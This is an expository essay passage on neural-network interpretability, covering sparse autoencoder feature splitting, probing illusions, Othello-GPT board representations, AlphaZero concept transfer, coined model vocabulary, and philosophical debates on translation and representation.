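Before researchers train a sparse autoencoder, they choose how many features it can learn. When it can learn more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a 2023 example, a small autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data in letters and digits. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between such decompositions.

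Splitting alone creates no conflict, since the labels "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be correct, just as an animal can be both a mammal and a dog. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders, besides splitting features, capture information in the activations that smaller ones miss. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Adding a feature that pointed in nearly the same direction as an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then counted the same thing twice. Adding a feature unlike any existing one usually improved it. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

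Large sparse autoencoders can combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents blue and square as perpendicular directions, and a blue square produces an activation with one unit of each. A small autoencoder with features for three colours and three shapes reconstructs this activation perfectly with two entries of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. If every direction has length 1, its "blue square" feature reconstructs the same activation with one entry of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the "blue square" feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

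Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, though the other four options were random. The second autoencoder also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out a good deal.

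They conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they remain unsure whether such a list exists. Their advice concerns which features to look for, so it differs from the interest-relativity claim. A correct label doesn't become wrong when a researcher with a different task uses it.

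The "blue square" case depends on the method, but more evidence could settle it. Researchers could strengthen the supposed direction for blue while the network processes a red circle. If this made the network treat the circle as blue, and the same worked for other shapes, colour would be a separate unit in the network regardless of what the autoencoder had found.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one correct decomposition. Biologists explain behaviour by neurons that fire, and explain the firing by ion channels that open and close, without treating either level as more real. On this pluralist view, several labels can be correct regardless of who is asking. But Williams and colleagues also want to judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. That would make correctness depend on interests only if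 usefulness were all that made a decomposition correct. The biological example doesn't show this, since ion channels open and close whether or not anyone needs to know about them.

### One neuron and three interpretations

Even before interpreters used sparse autoencoders, the label they gave a neuron could depend on their choice of data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, by finding the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. In a collection of Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

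They traced this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction lie in a different part of the space for each collection. Sentences on similar topics also lie close together, so the top ten tend to share a topic even if the direction represents nothing. Pairs of annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets they saw for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of those made up of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators also contributed, since one reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

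Someone who had seen only the Quora questions and labelled neuron 221 "songs" would have been missing evidence. The narrower claim, that among Quora questions it responds most strongly to those about songs, is true even for a researcher who cares only about novels. A researcher's purposes can still affect which collection she has in mind when she doesn't name one. A hospital that uses a network only on medical records might reasonably call a feature "fractures" although it also responds to broken promises in fiction. The label doesn't change how the feature responds, and a contextualist would say that it tacitly concerns medical records.

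About 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a pattern that held in all four collections, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activity increased. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs.

More recent tests ask how much a simple method could predict from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor and measures how much of the gap between the floor and the best possible score a probe closes:

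share of the gap = (probe score − floor) / (best possible score − floor)

Garg rechecked the claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. For places around the world, the published probes predicted about 90% of the variation in their coordinates, while the spelling of the names predicted 61%. For places within New York City, the larger model's probe predicted 36% and the spelling 33%, a difference too small to count. The label "location" therefore has good support for places around the world but almost none for places within the city.

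Another claim is that language models have a direction for truth. On a set of statements comparing two numbers, a method that used only the wording separated true from false with at least 97% accuracy, so a probe's success there is little evidence of such a direction. But when the text-only method was trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than guessing, while the published probes were right 97% of the time. The label "true" fits the translation result much better than a label about numbers does.

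A probe's score can also change with the data even when the representation is as good as before. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier studies. A probe for one statistic predicted 64% of its variation before the noise increased and 40% after. Yet the probe's share of the gap rose from 78% to 82%, because the added noise lowered the score that any method could reach.

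### Black and white, mine and theirs

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Placing a disc flips every line of the opponent's discs enclosed between it and another of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

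They then tried to read the board from the model's activations, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Some parts of the model also drew information only from the current player's earlier moves, or only from the opponent's, which fits the new labels.

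Coding each value as a number shows why the vocabulary matters. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

| Disc | Player to move | *c* | *t* | *m* = *c* × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (mine) |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (theirs) |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
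| White | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (mine) |

Since *t* × *t* is always 1, *c* also equals *m* × *t*. Each description therefore follows from the other, given whose turn it is.

Now suppose the model has one direction for *m* and another for *t*. A linear probe can only add up multiples of them, so its output is *am* + *bt* + *d* for some fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *d*. To read "mine" or "theirs", it is enough to set *a* to 1 and the others to 0. To read colour, the output must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

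1. For black discs, the two possible outputs are *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d*. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2*d*, must be positive.
2. For white discs, the two possible outputs are −*a* + *b* + *d* and *a* − *b* + *d*. Both must be negative, so their sum, which is again 2*d*, must be negative.
3. No number *d* is both positive and negative, so no linear probe can read colour on every move.

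A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*. But the probe itself may be computing the colour, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the original experiment. If the model had directions for *c* and *t* instead, the linear probes would have succeeded with colour and failed with "mine" and "theirs". The difference in accuracy is therefore evidence about the model, and doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the label.

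Experiments that change the activations do little to decide between the two vocabularies. Li and colleagues altered activations until their nonlinear probe reported a disc of the other colour, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding their "mine" direction. The average number of wrong predictions was 0.12 with the first method and 0.10 with the second, compared with 2.7 without intervention. Both methods worked because, on any single move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning it from "mine" to "theirs" or the reverse.

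The choice of data matters here too. If the researchers had looked only at positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have applied to the same discs, much as "cordate" and "renate" apply to the same animals. A linear probe for colour would have worked well, and both labels would have fitted the direction. Positions with White to move show that "black" is the wrong label. So this disagreement was due to missing evidence, which Nanda and colleagues supplied.

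Garg's retest supports the same conclusion. Its floor was a method that used who had placed each disc but ignored all flips, and it was right on 80% of squares. The linear probe for colour managed only 74%, so it gives no sign that the model keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap above the floor. When Garg used a weaker floor, based only on the square and the move number, the colour probe closed 33% of the gap. This doesn't conflict with the first result, because beating the weaker floor doesn't require the probe to show anything beyond who placed each disc.

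Nanda and colleagues concluded more generally that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Here both labels seem correct, since anyone who knows one quantity can calculate the other without further information. Choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Othello case is different, because the "mine" direction alone doesn't determine a disc's colour.

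The question of units also arises in Othello. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes can decode the board, although squares and colours are distinct concepts. "My disc on A4" may therefore be a compound concept, like "blue square".

### Whether an explanation is unique

Even when one direction in a network is labeled correctly, several explanations of how the network works might still fit. Take the task of determining whether exactly one of two statements is true. One algorithm checks that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two algorithms always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which it uses.

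Examining a network's internals may not settle which label is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical tasks of this kind so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal states equally well by the usual causal tests. These competing explanations resemble Quine's rival translation manuals, with the advantage that the researchers could produce them. Larger networks may not allow as many rival explanations, since a larger task usually gives researchers more intermediate steps to test.

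Some of these explanations may be true together. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have several mechanisms, including a simpler one for boards that are nearly full. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so an explanation that mentions the board and one that doesn't could each describe part of what happens.

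Sutter and colleagues (2025) describe a harder problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can map the network's states onto the algorithm's steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm by this definition if the map can be as complicated as we like. They even obtained a perfect match with a randomly weighted language model that couldn't do the algorithm's task. This is possible because the model's activations still distinguish one input from another, so a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself.

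Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but researchers then need a reason to think that networks represent things linearly. One reason is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it can use linearly readable information in a single step. This reason depends on what the next layer can do, not on what a researcher would like to know. It is incomplete, because layers also contain nonlinear steps and could use information in other forms.

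Researchers also disagree about which interventions to trust. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing part of an activation can give the illusion of having found where a network represents something. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that the definition behind this warning would also count as illusions intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. Both the limit on maps and the definition of an illusion are choices of method. The interpreter's purposes would matter too if, for example, an engineer who only wanted to control a network could correctly accept a map that a scientist should reject. But the engineer only needs to claim that certain changes have certain effects, and the scientist can accept that claim too.

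### Whether separately trained networks agree

If labels mostly reflected researchers' choices, we might expect little agreement between networks trained separately. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, argues that networks with different designs should converge if they discover real patterns. Research on the game Othello offers some support for this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and report that the models learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later work found linear representations of the board even in single-layer models, and clearer ones in deeper models.

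In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for a much broader claim: as networks become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one network was trained on images and another on text. Researchers making such comparisons need to check carefully for accidental correlations, which are more likely in larger networks.

Finding the same features in different networks doesn't show that those features are the right units. Even if ten networks all represented colours and shapes separately, a large autoencoder could find a "blue square" feature in every one of them. The features would match because the researchers had used the same tool. It would be better evidence if linear probes could read "mine" but not colour from all ten networks, since the probes could have found the opposite.

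Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether relations between neurons are enough to identify what they stand for. Lässig trained a thousand small networks to recognise handwritten digits and a thousand more with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig hid the neurons' labels and kept only a table of how similar each output neuron's connections were to every other's. A computer then tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten digits to the neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the average table of five networks with known labels.

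When networks were trained with dropout, the method identified every neuron correctly in all ten tested. Without dropout, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so networks with similar performance can differ in how far their internal relations single out one set of labels. The method also worked well between networks with different numbers of hidden neurons.

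With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is the same in both directions and swapping the two labels leaves the table unchanged. Each added neuron brings more relations, and with all ten in the dropout networks, only one assignment fitted well. This suggests that rich enough relations can rule out many rival translations, as Harman's comparison of uses requires. But training had already made each output neuron stand for one digit, and the computer had only ten digits to assign. There is no such list of possible labels for a feature in the middle of a language model. The method also depends on the five networks whose labels Lässig already knew, so it identifies a neuron by matching it with one that someone has already labelled.

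## Concepts with no match in the interpreter's language

Translation is limited in much the same way as Lässig's method, because it can only match an expression with one we already have. If an expression has meaning only by having a translation into our present language, nobody can mean anything that we can't already say. Harman noticed that his immanent notion of meaning had this consequence, and he gave three counterexamples to it.

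### Truth, quantum numbers and red

The first counterexample comes from logic. Let H be the home language, and suppose that a logician who uses a richer language has a word for truth in H. For every declarative sentence X of H, the word satisfies Tarski's requirement that X is true if and only if P, where P translates X. Suppose also that this word has a translation into H, "true-in-H". Then H contains a sentence we can call S:

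S is not true-in-H.

1. Tarski's requirement covers every declarative sentence of H, including S. So S is true-in-H if and only if S is not true-in-H.
2. If S is true-in-H, it follows that S is not true-in-H.
3. If S is not true-in-H, it follows that S is true-in-H.
4. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so the logician's word has no translation into H.

We can add the word to H if we apply it only to sentences of the old language. S contains the new word, so it isn't one of those sentences, and the contradiction disappears. But the enlarged language has no such word for its own sentences.

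English already has the word "true", and we apply it to English sentences all the time. In 1975 Kripke showed that a language can contain its own truth predicate if sentences like S are neither true nor false. But in such a language we can't truly say that S is not true, even though we seem to have discovered that it isn't. We have to move to another language to say so.

Harman's second counterexample is "quantum number", a term physicists use to describe the possible states of an atom. Someone who has never studied physics probably has no phrase, however long, that means to her what this term means to a physicist. Memorising a definition wouldn't be enough, because she would also have to learn to use the term to solve problems. By then, she would have a new concept, and her language would have changed.

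The third is the word "red" as a sighted person uses it. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of a blind child who used words such as "red" and "green" at the age of five. Harman thought that nothing in the child's language could mean what "red" meant in his, because she couldn't tell by looking whether something was red. Similarly, a creature with a sense we lack might say things we can't translate.

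Whether the child's concept lacks a match depends on what counts as a match. She learned "red" from people who can see, so her word plausibly refers to the same colour as theirs. If a translation only has to preserve reference, her "red" translates Harman's. It fails only by Harman's own standard, which requires the words to be used similarly.

### Harman's repair and its cost

Harman responded by weakening his account. He now counted an expression as meaningful if we can translate it into our present language or into one we can imagine coming to speak. We can imagine adding a truth predicate to our language, learning physics or acquiring a new sense, so we can understand that some expressions have uses we don't yet understand. He conceded that this becomes harder to make sense of as the imagined language gets further from our own.

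The repair creates a problem, because it is easy to add a word to a language. English speakers could start saying "gavagai", but this would show something about the islanders' word only if they used it as the islanders do. So similarity of use, much more than the home language, explains why the expression is meaningful.

It is also unclear how much we may imagine ourselves changing. Learning physics takes a few years of work, but perceiving the world by echoes, as a bat does, might require a different brain. If any change is allowed, then "we could come to use this expression" means little more than "somebody could use it".

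### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Harman assumed that we can have reason to count an expression as meaningful before we can translate it. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denied this for whole languages. He argued against the view that people from different cultures or periods organise the world with different systems of concepts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he associated a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that we can translate into one another. Speakers with a different scheme would then have a language that we can't translate into ours.

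Davidson first considered a complete failure of translation:

1. Suppose that certain creatures have a language that expresses a different scheme, and that we can't translate any of it.
2. If the scheme fits the creatures' experience, most of the sentences they accept should be true.
3. Our best account of what it is for the sentences of a language to be true is Tarski's, which pairs each sentence with a translation into our own language.
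4. So we don't understand what it would be for a language to be largely true and yet untranslatable.

He also thought that evidence that we couldn't interpret the creatures' noises at all would equally be evidence that they were not speaking.

Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation relies on charity, so the translator starts by assuming that she and the speakers broadly agree. When a sentence doesn't fit, she can attribute the difference either to what the speakers believe or to what they mean. In Davidson's example, a companion sees a ketch and calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but in different positions, so the companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. Davidson concluded that we can never be in a position to say that other people's concepts, rather than their beliefs, are radically different from ours.

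Stich reports a reply to the first argument in *A Content Theory of Belief*. We can imagine our beliefs changing one at a time until we are as hard to translate as any stranger. Or we can imagine a row of people that begins with us and ends with someone we can't understand, where each person's beliefs are much like the next person's. Since everyone in the row can talk to their neighbours, it would be strange if people stopped having a language at some point along it.

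Davidson had considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we could know that the Saturnians were translating rather than doing something else. This is a fair question about our evidence, but the argument from the row of people doesn't depend on our having evidence about the person at the far end.

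Nagel replied differently in 1986. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk to us about many things, but they could never understand general relativity. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing in the theory to understand, he would be wrong. We might be in the same position relative to some other creature.

Davidson's arguments are weaker against Harman's example of "quantum number" than against a language that can't be translated at all. Someone who can't translate the term still understands most of what physicists say, and can see that physicists agree about how to apply it. Davidson's example of ketches and yawls doesn't help him here either, because it depends on a choice between attributing different beliefs and attributing different meanings, and someone with no opinions about quantum numbers doesn't disagree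 with physicists about them.

### What the dog believes

A dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley, then stands barking at the foot of an oak. It seems natural to say he believes that the squirrel is in the oak tree. Stich points out that Fido might have behaved the same way if he had been chasing a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel. Fido may not know that squirrels are animals, or grasp the difference between living and non-living things. Once someone mentions this, the description of his belief no longer sounds quite right.

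Davidson used a similar example in the 1980s to argue that animals without language have no beliefs. He thought a dog could hardly believe that something was a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. Other philosophers found reports about animals unproblematic. Stich had once called the question moot, but later thought that the same report can be true in one conversation and false in another because the standard of similarity changes, as in Mrs T's case. An owner who wants to know why the dog is barking needs only a rough match in what the belief leads the dog to do, while a psychologist who studies how dogs classify things needs a much closer match.

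People's beliefs, unlike Fido's, also get some of their content from the language they share with others. Stich couldn't tell a wallaby from other animals of roughly that shape, yet he could believe that wallabies are marsupials because other speakers fix what "wallaby" refers to.

Stich suggests coining a word for Fido's concept, "furrel", which would apply to everything that Fido treats the same way as squirrels. We could then report that Fido believes there is a furrel in the oak. But this brings back the disjunction problem. When Fido chases the machine, his belief would be true, because the machine is a furrel, and it is hard to see how he could ever mistake anything else for a furrel. The definition also doesn't teach us to recognise furrels as Fido does, so we would have to watch him to find out what the word applied to.

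The philosopher Jacob Beck offered another explanation in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013). Anyone who thinks that animals really have thoughts should explain why nobody can say precisely what those thoughts are. Beck argued that the best explanation is probably that animal thought and human language differ in format, much as a map differs from a description in sentences. Sentences describing a map of a town will leave out some of the distances that the map shows. If Beck is right, a new noun like "furrel" won't solve the problem, because we would still have to use it in sentences.

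### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People have been naming ideas in chess for centuries, so it is a good place to look for ideas they have missed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but in 2022 *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes could find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

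They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, and searched for new ones like this:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction in which the positions in the preferred line scored at least as high as the corresponding positions in the others. They favoured directions with few non-zero numbers.
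2. They took positions that fitted this pattern and tested an earlier version of AlphaZero on them. They kept the direction only if the earlier version rarely chose the same move as the final one but could learn to do so from examples. This removed 97.6% of the directions.
3. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from activations recorded on AlphaZero's own games, and then from activations recorded on grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

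The third step is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem, because it compares games rather than what players understand. A grandmaster might understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts that were left. Each received three or four concepts that none of the others received. They solved about four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

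| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king less protected, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

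Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few players. The players may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had simply learned to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule out these explanations. The researchers did use such a control for the computer student, which improved much less after training on random positions than after training on examples of a concept. The result for the computer student is therefore better supported than the result for people, which is suggestive.

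The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any of the concepts. The researchers tried to describe the one in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term strategic ends, but warned that this might not capture it fully. They thought any description in ordinary language would make a new concept sound like an old one, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. But they also noted that players already know the separate elements of this plan and that only the combination was surprising. It may therefore be possible to describe the concept at great length in existing chess vocabulary. If so, it isn't untranslatable in the way "quantum number" is for someone who knows no physics.

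### New words for a network

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin new words for what they find in networks, partly because familiar labels encourage them to see human concepts everywhere. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. Calling its concept "sentimentₘ", with a subscript for "machine", would have reminded researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

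Stich describes anthropologists doing something similar when they can't find a good English sentence for a belief. They borrow the speakers' own words and explain at length how the belief fits with the speakers' other beliefs and with what they do. The borrowed word is uninformative without that explanation, and we would likewise need a long explanation of "sentimentₘ" before we could learn much about the neuron from it.

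Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they think the description would often be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house" we could still describe houses, but we couldn't easily form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in their title. It is also weaker than Harman's view that someone who hasn't learned physics can't express the concept of a quantum number, however long the description.

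Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching new words to a language model. The model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They added a new word *w* with its own embedding *E* and collected prompts containing *w*, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. They adjusted only *E* to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever *w* doesn't appear.

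In one experiment, researchers wanted a new word that would make Gemma, a small Google model, give more varied answers. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. If the right answer could be any of the nine, Gemma had only about a 20% chance of finding it even after 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length.

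Both of these words carry a human concept to the model. To carry one of the model's concepts to humans, the researchers had Gemma write several responses to each request and score them. They then trained a new word, written here as "goodₘ", using the highest-scoring responses as the preferred ones and the lowest-scoring as the rejected ones. When asked for "extremely goodₘ" responses, Gemma produced ones it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ" ones. When asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" tiramisu recipe, it refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. The training hadn't included "not", so the new word apparently combined with an ordinary one in roughly the right way.

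English can express what each of the three words means. "Goodₘ" means roughly "such that Gemma would give it a high score", and the researchers chose the examples by that criterion. The experiments show that a new word can help people control a model, but we already knew what each word was supposed to do.

In a follow-up study later in 2025, Hewitt and other researchers asked models to explain their new words in English. They tested each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model still behaved the same way. This is a direct test of translation by similarity of use. Some of the explanations that passed contained ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the concept. These words worked as synonyms for the model, but a human reader would learn nothing from them.

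### Whether learning a concept is translating it

In 1983 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued, in reply to Quine and Davidson, that learning a language doesn't guarantee that we can translate it into our own. He thought that the linguist who hears "Gavagai" could learn to pick out gavagais by features that English has no words for. She would then understand the islanders without being able to say in English what they said. Similarly, a student who has finished her physics course can report that a physicist believes an electron has a certain quantum number. She understands the physicist's term and uses it herself, but she hasn't translated it into the language she spoke before the course.

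Kuhn seems right about this. Learning changes a person's home language. After the course, the student can match the physicist's term with her own "quantum number", but only because she has acquired a word with the same use. Defenders of the translation claim can say that she still states the physicist's belief by matching it with an expression of her home language, but they have to admit that acquiring the expression was the difficult part and that nothing in her old language would have worked.

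She could also have repeated the physicist's words before the course, much as the blind child can repeat that tomatoes are red. Her report might have been correct, because her words would have referred to the right things. But repeating the words wouldn't have helped her understand what the physicist thought, and Harman wanted translation to provide that understanding.

The grandmasters may have gone further than she did in one respect, by learning a concept without learning a word for it. One of them could name the plan in the bishop puzzle and explain it to colleagues by showing them AlphaZero's solutions. But a few examples can fit more than one concept, as the islanders' answers to "Gavagai?" did. A player who had seen only the bishop puzzle might think the name means provoking a pawn move before giving up the queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen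 move and prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common.

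## When it is correct to say that a network has a concept

Schut and colleagues could teach AlphaZero's concepts only after deciding that certain directions in its network counted as concepts. Other researchers might set a different standard. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three standards that scientists apply when they say that an internal state represents something. The weakest requires only that the state carry information about the thing. A stricter one requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information.

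Information alone can't account for error. Suppose a woman puts on glasses that swap left and right, and reaches to her left for a cup on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is. But a scientist who knew about the glasses could work out the cup's position from her visual states as reliably as before. Her states carry the same amount of information, so we can't call them mistaken on the basis of information alone. A probe's accuracy on new texts can't account for error either, because it measures only information.

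### Harding's tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions that many philosophers place on representation into tests. A network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses this information to perform some task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

Consider a network that has to continue "The man with the children" with "is" or "are". We might suspect that its activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural. The information they carry about this is

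*I* = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property *Z* before we look at the activation *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the subjects are singular, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about *Z*.

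To test whether a network uses the information that a subject is singular, researchers change the activation so that probes for this property give less confident predictions, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a specific way, and might go from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to about 50% each. If it switched to 99% "was", the researchers would probably have disturbed its representation of tense instead.

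The third test is whether correcting a suspected misrepresentation reduces the network's error. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't rise, the explanation is probably wrong. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this test helps distinguish a network's mistake from a researcher's mistaken label.

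Nobody can carry out these tests perfectly. A probe only approximates how later layers read an activation, so Harding recommends training several and checking that the change affects all of them. Researchers also can hold only a finite list of other properties constant, so a property that nobody thought of could be responsible for the result. Comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size helps, but doesn't remove the problem.

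Harding's results are relative to a task that the researcher specifies. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less explanatory. Landau and Keren, by contrast, doubt that it makes sense to assess what a state represents apart from any task. Being relative to a task is no more subjective than being relative to a translation manual. Once we have specified the task, our wishes don't affect whether the output gets worse. But they can affect whether we call something a representation, because evidence from these tests comes in degrees, and Harding thinks that how much we require depends on what we want to explain.

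### Concepts and beliefs

Passing these tests might show that a network represents a word as a noun, or a person as a doctor, but not what the network believes, because the same concept can occur in very different thoughts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole sentence wouldn't show what a system believes, since it might believe that an earthquake has happened or have an earthquake as its goal.

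Philosophers call believing and wanting propositional attitudes. Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers should try to identify them. He proposes a "thought log" as a long-term aim, which would list a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

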